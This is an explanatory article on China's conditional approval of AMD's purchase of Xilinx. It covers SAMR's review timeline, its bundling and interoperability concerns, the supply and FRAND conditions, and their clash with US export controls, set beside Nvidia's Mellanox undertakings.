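# China's conditional approval of AMD's purchase of Xilinx in 2022

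## The deal and how China reviews mergers

In January 2022 China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) approved the purchase of Xilinx by Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), both American chip makers. SAMR, which has reviewed mergers in China since 2018, imposed conditions that bind the companies for at least six years. The deal was worth $35 billion when AMD announced it in October 2020. The case stands out partly because regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Singapore cleared the deal without conditions. It also stands out because the companies promised SAMR that they would keep supplying their chips to China, which became awkward once the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese customers.

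### The chips and the companies

A central processing unit (CPU) is a computer's main general-purpose chip. It executes a program's instructions more or less in order and can run almost any software. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but AI and scientific simulation use the same kind of arithmetic, so data centres install GPU accelerators to take heavy computation off the CPU.

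A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip containing a grid of small logic blocks with switchable wiring between them. The customer loads a file that sets the switches, making the chip a circuit for one job, such as filtering a radio signal or inspecting network traffic. Loading a different file changes the circuit. CPUs and GPUs, by contrast, have circuits fixed at the factory, and the customer changes only the software. An FPGA is usually slower and more expensive than a chip designed for the same job, so customers use FPGAs when they need too few chips to justify a custom design, or when the job may change after installation. Xilinx's FPGAs went into products from data-centre servers to smart cars, according to SiliconANGLE's *China conditionally approves AMD's proposed $35B purchase of Xilinx* (2022).

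AMD sold CPUs and GPUs. Xilinx sold FPGAs, along with larger chips that combine programmable circuits with ordinary processor cores. The two companies hardly competed, but they often had the same customers. A data-centre operator, for example, can put CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs in one server, where they exchange data over a standard connection.

AMD wanted Xilinx for roughly that reason. In its completion announcement, which UNIKO's Hardware (2022) carried in Chinese, AMD estimated the market open to the combined company at about $135 billion, across cloud computing, smart devices and "edge" equipment that processes data close to where it is produced. AMD also had to catch up with Intel, its main competitor in CPUs, which had bought the FPGA maker Altera in 2015 with China's clearance. The trade publication JW Insights expected AMD to build Xilinx's technology into its own CPUs and GPUs and compete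 more directly with Intel and Nvidia. AMD paid entirely in its own shares, and Xilinx's chief executive, Victor Peng, stayed on to run a new division for the programmable chips.

### Why two American companies needed Chinese consent

China, like the European Union, decides which mergers to review by where the companies sell, regardless of their nationality. Under the rules in force from 2020 to 2022, companies had to notify a deal if at least two of them had each sold more than 400 million yuan (about $60 million) in China in the previous year, and if all of them together had sold more than either 10 billion yuan worldwide or 2 billion yuan in China. These are low thresholds for large chip companies. In SAMR's annual report on antitrust enforcement, *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2022)*, officials acknowledged that the thresholds had not kept up with economic growth and described a draft that would raise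 the three figures to 800 million, 12 billion and 4 billion yuan. The increase came in January 2024, and filings fell by 16 percent that year, according to the article *China Merger Control*. The agency routinely reviews deals between foreign companies, which made up 297 of the 794 cases it finished in 2022. It attached conditions to only five of the 794, including AMD's.

Companies that have to notify a deal may not close it until SAMR clears it. At the time, the fine for breaking this rule was at most 500,000 yuan, or about $73,000. Lawmakers raised the maximum in 2022 to 5 million yuan for deals that don't harm competition and 10 percent of a year's revenue for those that do, according to Davis Polk's *China Antitrust Review 2022*. But SAMR could also order companies to undo a deal, and a company with large sales in China has more to lose there than a fine. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM),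 which reviewed mergers before SAMR, had fined AMD and its partner Tianjin Haiguang 150,000 yuan each for setting up two joint ventures in 2016 without notifying it, according to its ruling, *商务部行政处罚决定书* (2018). The ministry found no harm to competition and took into account that both companies had reported themselves.

What SAMR weighs once it has a filing goes beyond prices and market shares. The Anti-Monopoly Law lists

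- the companies' market shares and their power over the market,
- how concentrated the market is,
- the effect on market entry and technological progress,
- the effect on consumers and on other businesses,
- the effect on the development of the national economy,

and then adds any other factor the agency thinks relevant to competition. The national economy is the item that foreign lawyers watch. It lets SAMR count a consequence for Chinese industry as a consequence of the merger, and the law sets no rule for how much weight such a consequence should get. SAMR did not hide this side of its work. In the annual report it described its conditional approvals of 2022, in chips and air transport among other industries, as protecting the interests of companies up and down the supply chain as well as fair competition.

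SAMR also consults widely. Monaghan, Shan and Wang, lawyers at O'Melveny who compared the six deals that SAMR cleared with conditions between January 2021 and January 2022, report that it routinely seeks the views of the ministries responsible for the industry (for technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology), Chinese trade associations, Chinese customers of the merging companies, and competitors. In the AMD case, SAMR asked companies in the industry how they would define the markets and what shares they saw in them, according to an MLex report that Zafar cites secondhand in *AMD's Xilinx Acquisition Enters Second Phase Of Chinese Regulatory Scrutiny*. Regulators in Brussels and London also normally ask rivals and customers, who know the market best. But a domestic chip maker, or a ministry whose job is to build up domestic chip makers, also stands to gain from whatever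 conditions SAMR obtains. Monaghan and colleagues think SAMR is especially receptive to these groups, and they warn that their objections can complicate a review considerably.

### The review clock

On paper a Chinese review has three phases and lasts at most 180 days.

1. SAMR has 30 days to clear the deal or decide that it needs a closer look.
2. The closer look may take another 90 days.
3. SAMR may add up to 60 days more, if the companies agree, if their documents turn out to be inaccurate, or if circumstances have changed significantly since the filing.

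If SAMR lets a deadline pass without a decision, the companies may go ahead.

Most reviews finish well before the time limit. About 80 percent of filings count as "simple" cases, and before August 2022 these took around 15 days on average from acceptance to clearance, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Chinese Merger Control after the Big Antitrust Reform 2022*.

The review period starts when SAMR declares the filing complete, not when the companies file, as Clifford Chance's *Merger Control in China* (2023) points out, and no law limits how long SAMR may take to do so. For ordinary complex cases, it had been taking one to two months. For chip deals, Monaghan and colleagues write, it had recently extended this stage to three months and begun asking selected companies for their views during it. They consider this an improvement because the substantive work starts earlier.

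The other reason is that the 180 days could start again. When SAMR was not ready to decide by the end of the third phase, the companies asked to withdraw their filing, SAMR agreed, and they filed again, which restarted the count. Companies still negotiating conditions would much rather give SAMR more time than have it prohibit the merger. The deal would have gone through if SAMR had let the deadline pass without a decision, but SAMR would not have done that while it had unresolved objections. All six of the deals that Monaghan and colleagues studied were withdrawn and refiled at least once.

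AMD and Xilinx did so too. The dates come from SAMR's annual report:

| Stage | Legal limit | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMR checks that the filing is complete | None | 19 January to 7 April 2021 | 78 |
| First review | 180 days | 7 April to 30 September 2021 | 176 |
| Second review, after refiling | 180 days | 30 September 2021 to 21 January 2022 | 113 |

The companies withdrew their filing with four days left and refiled. SAMR had taken 78 days to accept the first filing but accepted the new one the same day, which suggests that both sides treated the refiling as a formality. SAMR's report doesn't give the dates on which the second and third phases began. If each phase ran its full length, the first review entered its second phase around 7 May and its third around 5 August, and the final decision came in the second phase of the second review. The process took 367 days from the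 first filing, close to the average of 362 for the six deals.

A lack of staff may explain some of the delay. Monaghan and colleagues put SAMR's antitrust workforce at 40 to 50 officials in 2021. *China Merger Control* gives a figure of about 20, presumably counting only those who review mergers, against 117 at the European Commission. But staffing can't explain all of the delay, because the same officials were clearing simple cases in two weeks. Monaghan and colleagues find that reviews run long when SAMR sees a competition problem and the government also has an industrial interest in the sector, and both conditions applied to chips.

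Under the old system, SAMR had a fixed term to review a merger and relied on the companies to restart the clock by refiling, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Antitrust Enforcement* (2023). An amendment to the Anti-Monopoly Law replaced refiling with a power to suspend the review, but it took effect in August 2022, too late for AMD. SAMR can now do this if the companies fail to provide documents it needs, if new facts that matter to the outcome need checking, or if proposed conditions need more study and the companies ask for a pause.

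The change reduced paperwork, but there is little sign that it shortened reviews. In a review of China's 2025 merger decisions, Emch (2025) calculated that SAMR had stopped the clock in around 80 percent of the cases since 2022 that ended in conditions or a prohibition. About half of those pauses lasted more than six months, which is longer than the full new review period that companies used to get by refiling.

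### From signing to closing

AMD and Xilinx signed their merger agreement on 26 October 2020 and announced it the next day. The first clearance came in the United States, where companies notify the antitrust agencies of a large merger and then enter a waiting period, during which the agencies can open a full investigation. The agencies did not open one, and the period expired on 11 January 2021, eight days before the companies filed in China.

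The CMA, Britain's competition authority, cleared the deal on 29 June, and the European Commission cleared it on 30 June. According to the European Commission's *Case M.10097* (2021), the Commission received the formal notification on 26 May, so its official review took 35 days. Companies usually hold informal talks with the Commission before notifying it, so the official dates overstate how much faster its review was than China's. By 1 July, AIwire's *With Approvals in from the EC and the UK, AMD's $35B Acquisition* (2021) was reporting that the deal now depended on China's approval. Singapore's competition commission, CCCS (2021), accepted AMD's application on 4 May and cleared the deal on 30 August.

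AMD had told investors to expect every approval by the end of 2021. On 30 December, AMD (2021) announced that the process was not complete and that it now expected to close the deal in the first quarter of 2022. It did not name China, though every other major regulator had finished by then. Negotiations over conditions were already under way. The final list of promises, AMD and Xilinx's *关于超威半导体公司收购赛灵思公司股权案的附加限制性条件承诺方案* (2022), is dated 13 January 2022, but the published file still has a lawyer's drafting note at the top marked "7/12/2021", which could mean 12 July or 7 December. SAMR made its decision on 21 January, eight days after the date of the final text and 452 days after the signing. (Monaghan and colleagues give 391 days, which does not fit their own dates.) SAMR published the decision on 27 January.

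Even then the companies could not close, because an American clearance is good for one year and theirs had expired during the Chinese review. They filed again in the United States on 10 January 2022, and the new waiting period ran until 9 February, as MLex's *AMD and Xilinx refile US antitrust paperwork after previous filing's one-year expiration* (2022) reports. A second filing of this kind usually gets the same answer as the first, but it is still a fresh review, and Monaghan and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee the result if the US administration has changed in the meantime. The administration had changed in this case, as the first waiting period expired nine days before Joe Biden took office. The agencies again raised no objection. On 10 February AMD (2022) announced that it had all the approvals it needed, and the purchase closed on 14 February, almost sixteen months after the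 signing.

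## What harm SAMR feared and what the companies promised

Any harm from the purchase had to come from conglomerate effects, meaning harm to competition from joining companies whose products do not compete but are sold to the same customers. The purchase did not remove a competitor from any market. Customers told the European Commission that an FPGA is almost never a realistic substitute for a CPU or a GPU. Also, neither company sold parts that went into the other's products.

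The usual worry in such cases is bundling. A company that is strong in one product sells it only together with a weaker one, or charges more for it alone, so rivals of the weaker product lose sales. Competition lawyers call this foreclosure when rivals lose so many that they can no longer compete properly. The European guidelines assume that most conglomerate mergers are harmless, since a company with two related products can often make them work better together or sell them more cheaply.

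### SAMR's theory of harm

SAMR looked at three markets: data-centre CPUs, data-centre FPGAs and GPU accelerators, according to Caselex's *Merger between Advanced Micro Devices Inc* (2022). It considered competition both worldwide and in China, as the law firm Ashurst's *CN09* reports. Its theory started from Xilinx's strength in FPGAs. The Clifford Chance lawyers Bai, Man and Yan (2022), in *An Overview of Recent FRAND Remedies in China*, report that SAMR thought customers generally bought FPGAs together with CPUs and GPU accelerators, and that FPGAs were necessary for designing and upgrading those chips. SAMR feared that the combined company would

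- make customers who wanted its FPGAs take AMD's CPUs or GPU accelerators too,
- refuse to supply FPGAs to rival makers of CPUs and GPU accelerators, or
- reduce interoperability, so that Xilinx's FPGAs worked less well with rivals' chips than with AMD's.

SAMR added that new competitors were unlikely to appear soon, because entering these markets takes a great deal of money and technology. Evidence from the European Commission's review supports this. Chip makers told the Commission that developing a new chip takes three to five years, and that no established maker of other chips had developed FPGAs from scratch. But high barriers to entry only make harm last longer, and don't show that bundling would work in the first place.

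### Why Brussels, London and Singapore disagreed

Lawyers' summaries of SAMR's decision give no market shares for AMD or Xilinx. The other authorities published shares as ranges, to protect business secrets. These are the European Commission's figures for worldwide sales by value in 2020:

| Market | AMD or Xilinx | Largest rival |
|---|---|---|
| FPGAs for data centres | Xilinx, 50–60% | Intel, 40–50% |
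| All FPGAs | Xilinx, 50–60% | Intel, 30–40% |
| CPUs for servers | AMD, 5–10% | Intel, 90–100% |
| GPUs for data centres | AMD, 0–5% | Nvidia, 90–100% |

The British and Singaporean ranges are consistent with these. However, the shares rest largely on the companies' own estimates, and the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. of Xilinx, Inc* (2021) notes that some of them did not match the revenues competitors reported. The CMA relied more on the shares' relative sizes than on the exact numbers.

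Xilinx's share of the FPGA market was large enough to make bundling worth investigating. Britain's competition regulator reasoned that very few CPUs are sold to customers who also want an FPGA. As an invented example, suppose that customers buy 5 of every 100 server CPUs alongside an FPGA, and that Xilinx supplies the FPGA in 60 percent of those cases. If the combined company refused to sell an FPGA without an AMD CPU, it could affect at most 5 × 0.6 = 3 of the 100 CPU sales. Rival CPU makers could compete for the other 97 as before. They would probably keep some of the 3 as well, because some customers would rather change their FPGA than their CPU.

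The hypothetical 5 percent is not unreasonably low. Most companies that answered the CMA did not use FPGAs with their data-centre CPUs, and the highest figure it quotes from those that did is about 10 to 15 percent. If customers bought 15 percent of server CPUs with an FPGA, the bundle would affect 9 percent of sales, given Xilinx's 60 percent share. AMD argued in Brussels that officials had accepted in an earlier case that a bundle affecting 30 percent of a market or less does no harm. A bundle would reach that level only if customers bought half of all server CPUs with an FPGA.

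The combined company may have had little incentive to force customers to buy its CPUs and FPGAs together. Every customer who responded on this point told the CMA that the choice of CPU mattered much more than the choice of FPGA when designing a server, so a forced bundle would be more likely to lose FPGA sales than to gain CPU sales. AMD made a similar argument to the European Commission about industrial customers, who bought roughly 90 percent of Xilinx's FPGAs. It estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the FPGAs in the relevant industries worked without a CPU, and that its own CPU sales there would have to grow 150 to 200 times to make up for the lost FPGA sales. This estimate may be too favourable to AMD, since other companies told the Commission that most FPGAs are used with a CPU. But the argument about foreclosure depends on most CPUs being used without an FPGA, which nobody disputed.

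Intel's purchase of Altera had also tested whether a company selling both CPUs and FPGAs would force customers to buy them together, since Intel was far stronger in CPUs in 2015 than AMD would be in 2021. The European Commission found that Intel had offered occasional discounts to customers who bought both but had never required them to do so, and AMD had taken some of Intel's CPU business in the meantime. Intel could also respond to any AMD bundle with its own.

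Weaker interoperability looked just as unattractive. CPUs and FPGAs from different makers connect through PCIe, an open standard that no single company controls. Customers like to pick the best chip of each kind, so a maker whose FPGAs worked badly over PCIe would lose them to Intel. Singapore's *Grounds of Decision* (CCCS, 2021) reached the same conclusion and added that no customer had described Xilinx's FPGAs as indispensable.

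The other authorities' evidence conflicts most directly with SAMR's on GPUs. SAMR's theory was that customers generally bought FPGAs and GPU accelerators together. All the customers who answered CCCS said the two were not complementary, and most of those who answered the European Commission said they rarely used them together. The CMA understood them to be alternatives in data centres, where either can take work off the CPU. Besides, the GPU rival at risk of foreclosure was Nvidia, which had more than 90 percent of the market.

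Few companies complained. Of the 30 that CCCS contacted, 14 replied, and none had concerns. The European Commission received no complaints. Two companies told the CMA they feared bundles involving SmartNICs, network cards that take over some of the CPU's work, but the CMA thought AMD's position in CPUs was too small for such bundling.

### What would have to be different in China

SAMR's fear of bundling would be justified only if the Chinese market differed from the world market in some important way. Chinese data centres might pair CPUs with FPGAs much more often than others do, but the difference would have to be enormous. Some companies told the European Commission that trade restrictions and geopolitics might affect competition in China, but most saw no need to treat China as a separate market.

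A stronger argument is that the merger could hurt smaller CPU makers. Most server CPUs use x86, an instruction set (the basic language of a processor) that only Intel and AMD have access to. Chinese makers of server CPUs such as HiSilicon and Phytium have used the main alternative, which comes from the British company ARM. Each had less than 5 percent of the world market. Before the merger, they could buy data-centre FPGAs from Xilinx, which had no competing CPU business to favour. Afterwards, both large suppliers of data-centre FPGAs would also compete with them in CPUs.

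The European Commission concluded that small CPU makers would still have plenty of customers who don't need FPGAs. That is convincing for the market as a whole. But if a small company sold mainly to customers who also use FPGAs, such as telecoms equipment makers, a bundle could threaten much more than 3% of its sales.

SAMR's fear that the combined company would refuse to supply rivals is harder to dismiss. SAMR described FPGAs as necessary for designing CPUs and GPU accelerators. It may have meant prototyping, in which engineers load a new chip's design into FPGAs and test it before paying to manufacture it. A designer needs only a few FPGAs for this, so the British calculation about CPU sales doesn't show how much a refusal would hurt. A Chinese company developing its own processor would depend on a competitor for this tool even if it bought FPGAs from Intel instead, because Intel also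 sells processors.

### The five groups of conditions

AMD and Xilinx submitted only behavioural conditions, which are promises about future conduct rather than the sale of part of a business. SAMR's concerns were about data centres and GPU accelerators, but the promises cover AMD's CPUs and GPUs without that limit, which on a plain reading includes chips for laptops and games.

When selling in China, the companies may not force customers to buy AMD's CPUs, AMD's GPUs and Xilinx's FPGAs together, or stop them from buying or using one of these products separately. They also may not discriminate in price, service or software features against customers who buy separately. Read strictly, the ban on price discrimination would rule out a discount for buying two products together. The European Commission treated such discounts as a common practice that often does no harm.

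**Continued supply.** The companies must keep supplying the Chinese market with all three products, and related software and accessories, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. They must honour existing contracts unless the customer ends them, treat customers alike under the same conditions, and not refuse, restrict or delay supply. US export controls later made this promise difficult to keep. This group also contains the clauses on cooperation, prices and research, which go furthest beyond the harms SAMR said it feared.

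The combined company must keep developing Xilinx's FPGAs and keep them available and as flexible and programmable as before. Development must follow Xilinx's earlier plans and remain compatible with ARM-based processors. Xilinx sold 20 to 30 percent of its FPGAs as part of larger chips, which usually included an ARM-based processor. AMD makes x86 processors and might want to replace the ARM-based ones with its own, which would be awkward for customers whose software runs on ARM.

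AMD's CPUs and GPUs must work with other makers' FPGAs at least as well as with Xilinx's, and Xilinx's FPGAs must work with other makers' CPUs and GPUs at least as well as with AMD's. Rivals must be able to keep connecting through PCIe or its successor. When the combined company upgrades how its chips connect through these standards, it must give rivals the relevant information, functions and samples within 90 days.

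This condition is stricter than it may look. The European Commission considered whether AMD might develop a faster private connection between its own chips while still fully supporting PCIe. It regarded this as an improvement in quality for customers who bought both kinds of chip, and did not expect it to shut anyone out of the market. Under the Chinese conditions, such a connection would seem to be a breach unless rivals' chips could work equally well. AMD bought Xilinx partly to combine the two companies' technology, so the condition could limit what it gains from the purchase. The 90 days, however, may give the combined company's engineers a head start over rivals.

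Makers of CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs sometimes have to show each other confidential plans so that their chips will work together. After the purchase, a CPU maker that had shared its plans with Xilinx would be sharing them with AMD. The companies therefore promised to sign confidentiality agreements that list the protected information, the employees who may see it and the penalties for a breach. They must also store each kind of rival's information in separate, unconnected hardware systems and train managers and staff in the rules. Bai and colleagues do not include the misuse of secrets among the three fears they list for this case, but it follows from the same situation.

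### Protecting customers or promoting industry?

Several clauses in the supply group are less closely related to bundling, refusal to supply or interoperability. The companies promised to extend their existing cooperation with Chinese companies. They promised that prices, delivery times and service would be no worse for customers than before the deal. They also promised to spend at least as much as before on research into CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs in China, without materially changing their business model.

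Bloomberg's *China Approves AMD's $35 Billion Acquisition of Chipmaker Xilinx* (2022) described the cooperation clause as an obligation to work with and support local partners. The clause itself is vaguer. It does not use the word "support", name any partners, projects or sums of money, or mention AMD's joint ventures with Tianjin Haiguang.

The clause on prices can be defended as protection for customers, since a duty to supply would do little for them if the supplier could double the price or deliver a year late. Small customers may need this protection most. Some told CCCS that they bought too little to have much bargaining power, and CCCS noted that a chip shortage weakens customers further. But unlike the price cap in SK Hynix's purchase of an Intel memory business, which SAMR had approved a month earlier, AMD's promise makes no allowance for inflation or the cost of materials. It also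 gives no method for setting the "earlier" price of a chip that did not exist before the deal. Bai and colleagues find it unclear whether the requirement applies to existing contracts.

Industrial policy explains the clauses on research and on further cooperation with Chinese companies better than SAMR's fears about bundling and rivals' access to FPGAs do. Local engineers help customers adapt chips to their products, so a company that closed its Chinese laboratories might serve Chinese customers less well. But the size of those laboratories would not affect how easily the combined company could bundle its products, and closing them would not by itself deprive a rival of FPGAs. Further cooperation with Chinese companies doesn't address those fears either.

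Bai and colleagues also see signs of national economic concerns and of lobbying by interested companies in the unusual conditions that SAMR attached to this and other deals. They note that SAMR required FRAND terms for CPUs and GPU accelerators, although it had not found that the companies had significant market power in those products. Authorities outside China usually limit such a duty to the product that causes the concern. Chinese law allows SAMR to consider the national economy, so none of this was improper under its own rules. But the full list of conditions is therefore poor evidence of how much harm SAMR expected from the merger itself.

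### Monitoring and release

The combined company must get SAMR's approval for a plan to carry out the conditions and report on its progress every six months. It must also hire a monitoring trustee, an outside party that checks the company's compliance and reports to SAMR. The company pays the trustee, but SAMR vets the choice. SAMR may also check compliance itself, and it can act under the Anti-Monopoly Law if the company breaks a condition.

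The trustee must engage a neutral technical expert to assess whether the FPGAs have become less flexible or programmable and whether interoperability has worsened. An engineer can test for both, for example by measuring how fast an FPGA exchanges data with an AMD processor and with a rival's.

The commercial promises are harder to check. Bai and colleagues say that trustees in China are usually law or accounting firms, which they think are better at supervising the sale of a business than at judging whether two chip customers have received equivalent terms. They also doubt that SAMR has the expertise or staff to judge this. Customers can complain to the trustee or to SAMR, and complaints have reportedly led to investigations in other cases, but China has no formal procedure that protects those who complain. In some European cases, a customer that thinks its terms are unfair can use a fast-track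 dispute procedure and then go to arbitration. AMD and Xilinx's text includes no such procedure, so a Chinese customer that suspects it is paying too much depends on the trustee to investigate.

The conditions last six years from the date SAMR's decision took effect, until January 2028. After that, the combined company may apply to SAMR for release. The need to apply suggests that the conditions do not lapse automatically, but the wording is ambiguous because the same paragraph describes them as valid for six years. *China's market regulator conditionally approves Advanced Micro Devices' planned purchase of Xilinx* (2022), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, supports the stricter reading. It reported from SAMR's notice that the regulator would decide whether to remove the conditions based on AMD's application and market share. If so, success in the market could make it harder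 for AMD to get released.

The text sets neither a test nor a deadline for SAMR's decision. The half-yearly reports continue until the conditions end. The company can also apply early to have the conditions changed or lifted if market competition or the company itself has changed substantially.

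## The promise to supply China and US export controls

Read literally, AMD's promise to supply China conflicts with US export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain chips abroad. In the text that AMD and Xilinx submitted, the ban on refusing, restricting or delaying supply has no exception for foreign law. If a Chinese cloud company orders a GPU that needs a US licence, AMD has to delay the order while American officials consider the application, and refuse the order if they deny the licence. AMD can't ship without the licence, because breaking US export law can be a crime.

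Both sides could have foreseen this in January 2022. In May 2019 the US government had put Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had bought Xilinx's chips, on a list of customers that American companies needed a licence to supply. In June 2019 it added AMD's joint-venture partner, Tianjin Haiguang. So the missing exception probably wasn't an oversight, though the text doesn't show whether AMD asked for one.

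The wording gives AMD some arguments. AMD promised to "continue" supplying whole families of products, and the text doesn't list specific models, so AMD could argue that selling China a weaker GPU keeps the promise. The ban on treating customers differently applies only when conditions are the same, and a customer that can't legally receive a chip is arguably not in the same position as one that can. But the ban on refusing or restricting supply doesn't have that limit.

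AMD's right to ask SAMR for early changes to the conditions might also help. A new US rule is not itself a change in market competition or in the company, but its effects might count as one. If AMD's best GPUs are no longer sold in China, for example, competition there has changed. But SAMR decides whether to change the conditions, and nothing in the text suspends the promise while it decides.

### What US law stopped AMD from selling

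Until 2022, the export controls that mattered most to AMD and Xilinx targeted particular Chinese customers. In August 2022, six months after the purchase closed, the US government began restricting data-centre GPUs by their performance, for all buyers in China. It told AMD that the company would need a licence to sell China the MI250, then its top data-centre GPU.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued a general export rule covering chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Chip makers could avoid the rule by slowing the connections, as Nvidia did with its H800 GPU. A year later the department dropped the connection threshold, so the rule then covered the H800 and AMD's new MI300 series.

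AMD then offered China a weaker GPU, the MI308, but in April 2025 the US government required a licence for that chip too. AMD told investors to expect charges of up to about $800 million for chips it had made or ordered and might not be able to sell. The government later granted some licences, and AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

Most of Xilinx's FPGAs stayed below the export-control thresholds. The 2023 rule covered two chips in its Versal family, which combine programmable circuits with processors for AI. The conflict between the supply promise and the controls is therefore mainly about data-centre GPUs, where AMD was weak. It only marginally involves FPGAs, whose strong market position had worried SAMR.

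### Nvidia's promise and the investigation

Nvidia made a similar promise two years before AMD, and SAMR has accused Nvidia of breaking the conditions of its approval. In 2020 Nvidia bought the Israeli company Mellanox for $6.9 billion, according to Globes' *To buy Mellanox, Nvidia made covert China deal* (2026). Mellanox's networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. The company had earned $372 million of its $1.3 billion revenue in China the year before, so the deal needed SAMR's consent.

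SAMR approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in April 2020 with seven conditions, but published only five and withheld two as confidential. Lawyers at the law firm Akin Gump said at the time that this appeared to be the regulator's first published ruling with redactions, and suggested national security as a possible reason, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia's China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026).

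The published conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox closely resemble AMD's. The Nvidia column below is based on EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026), a summary of the decision, so it may omit smaller differences in wording.

| Subject | Nvidia and Mellanox, 2020 | AMD and Xilinx, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Bundling | No forced bundles or unreasonable conditions | No forced bundles or unreasonable conditions |
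| Supply to China | Continue on FRAND terms | Continue on FRAND terms; do not refuse, restrict or delay |
| Interoperability | Nvidia's GPU accelerators with rivals' networking equipment, and Mellanox's equipment with rivals' accelerators | AMD's CPUs and GPUs with rivals' FPGAs, and Xilinx's FPGAs with rivals' CPUs and GPUs |
| Rivals' secrets | Protect other manufacturers' information | Protect other manufacturers' information |
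| The acquired product | Keep Mellanox's open-source commitments for communications software | Keep FPGAs flexible, programmable and compatible with ARM-based processors |
| Withheld conditions | Two | None marked in the published text |
| Release | Companies may apply after six years | Company may apply after six years |

SAMR had the same three fears as in AMD's case, and it also thought that Nvidia and Mellanox might misuse competitors' sensitive information.

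US export controls then put Nvidia in the same position as AMD. China Money Network reports that Nvidia's filings described both a duty to keep supplying GPU accelerators under its agreement with Beijing and a duty to follow US export controls. Nvidia responded by selling China less powerful products that US rules still allowed.

In December 2024 SAMR opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. According to Fortune (2025), the company's August 2025 stock filing indicated that officials were asking whether obeying US export controls amounted to discrimination. In September 2025 SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the Anti-Monopoly Law and the terms of the Mellanox approval.

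According to a syndicated Reuters story, *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), Nvidia later said in its filings that the findings concerned its compliance with US export controls, which had required it to supply China with less powerful products. If that is right, SAMR has provisionally rejected the argument that a company keeps its promise by selling a weaker GPU. The explanation comes from Nvidia, which would rather investors blamed US law than its own conduct, but it is consistent with the questions Nvidia had reported in August.

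By early December 2026, almost fifteen months after the preliminary finding, SAMR had not announced a final one. So it had not settled whether a company can break a Chinese merger condition by obeying its own country's laws, or what the penalty would be.

### Did Nvidia put the Chinese promise first?

CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing, hidden from the U.S.* (2026) makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Nvidia's agreement with China helped state-controlled companies get around US export controls. Its evidence is a set of Chinese corporate and government filings. In one, from May 2024, a company majority-owned by a Chinese state fund disclosed a cluster of about 1,000 H800 chips linked by Mellanox equipment. Another records a sale of servers containing hundreds more H800s, worth at least $18 million. The parties signed the contract in September 2023, and the servers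 arrived in November, just after the ban on the H800 took effect.

Both filings show that restricted chips were in use in China, but neither shows when Nvidia sold them. The sales were legal if the chips entered the country before the ban, as China Money Network's summary of the investigation notes. Nvidia says it has always complied with export rules. SAMR published the supply condition in 2020, but CBS News reports that Nvidia took more than three years to tell investors about the agreement.

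The filings help explain why China cared about Mellanox. A fast network lets a customer combine many weaker chips into a system powerful enough to train large AI models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in a technical report that it had trained its model on lower-grade Nvidia chips connected this way. Access to Mellanox's equipment therefore became more valuable to Chinese customers once the US government restricted exports of the best GPUs.

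### The undertaking to keep Mellanox in Israel

One of Nvidia's unpublished promises became public on 2 December 2026, when two committees of the US House of Representatives interviewed its general counsel, Tim Teter, in private. John Moolenaar, who chairs one of the committees, said that day that Teter had revealed a "secret agreement" with the Chinese Communist Party. He said Nvidia had agreed "not to onshore critical technology to the United States" as a condition of the purchase (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Moolenaar did not say what technology he meant or whether the promise was still in force.

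The committees published the transcript five days later. Teter was under oath, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). He described the promise in milder terms. According to the Associated Press's *Nvidia Agreed to 'Non Public' Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026), he said the Chinese regulators did not want Nvidia to "all of a sudden turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" and so cut off Chinese customers. When his questioners called the clauses confidential, he objected: "I would say non-public, not confidential from you all."

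Another version of the agency's story, ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to 'non public' conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), specifies that Nvidia agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel, which Teter said it had planned to do anyway. If so, the promise required little change from Nvidia in 2020, though the company gave up the freedom to change its plans. Trade experts whom CBS News consulted had read Moolenaar's phrase as a promise about where Nvidia would manufacture Mellanox products, but the agency does not report Teter's testimony that way.

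The location matters because US export law covers goods made in the United States wherever they go, but covers foreign-made goods only in certain cases, for example if they contain enough American parts or are made with certain American technology. Equipment designed in Israel can therefore be easier to sell to China than the same equipment designed in California. Teter's account suggests that SAMR had thought about this in 2020, more than two years before the US government restricted GPUs by performance, and that it wanted some protection against US law as well as against Nvidia's commercial interests.

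The Associated Press reports that Nvidia's concession was redacted in documents, which suggests that it is one of the two conditions SAMR withheld. Reuters, writing before the transcript came out, could not establish whether it was. Even if it is, the other withheld condition remains unknown.

### What this means for AMD

Going by the published terms, AMD's supply promise is at least as strict as Nvidia's. If SAMR's final ruling is that Nvidia breached its terms by obeying US export controls, SAMR could apply the same reasoning to AMD, which has also had to withhold its best GPUs from China and offer a weaker one there. AMD's terms explicitly ban it from restricting supply, which would make its defence harder.

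That doesn't make a case against AMD likely, because SAMR can choose which companies to pursue. Nvidia dominated the market for data-centre GPUs, so Chinese customers had much more to lose from restrictions on its chips than on AMD's. AMD can also point out that it may still sell China most of the CPUs and FPGAs that its promise covers.

AMD's published conditions contain no counterpart to Nvidia's undertaking about Israel, which would have made less sense for AMD. AMD and Xilinx were both American, so their technology was already subject to US law and SAMR could not protect Chinese customers by keeping it elsewhere. The closest condition is AMD's promise to maintain research spending in China, but that doesn't exempt its chips from US export controls. Nvidia's case also shows that the published conditions may not be the full agreement. AMD's text has no visible gaps, but that alone doesn't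 rule out a separate undertaking.

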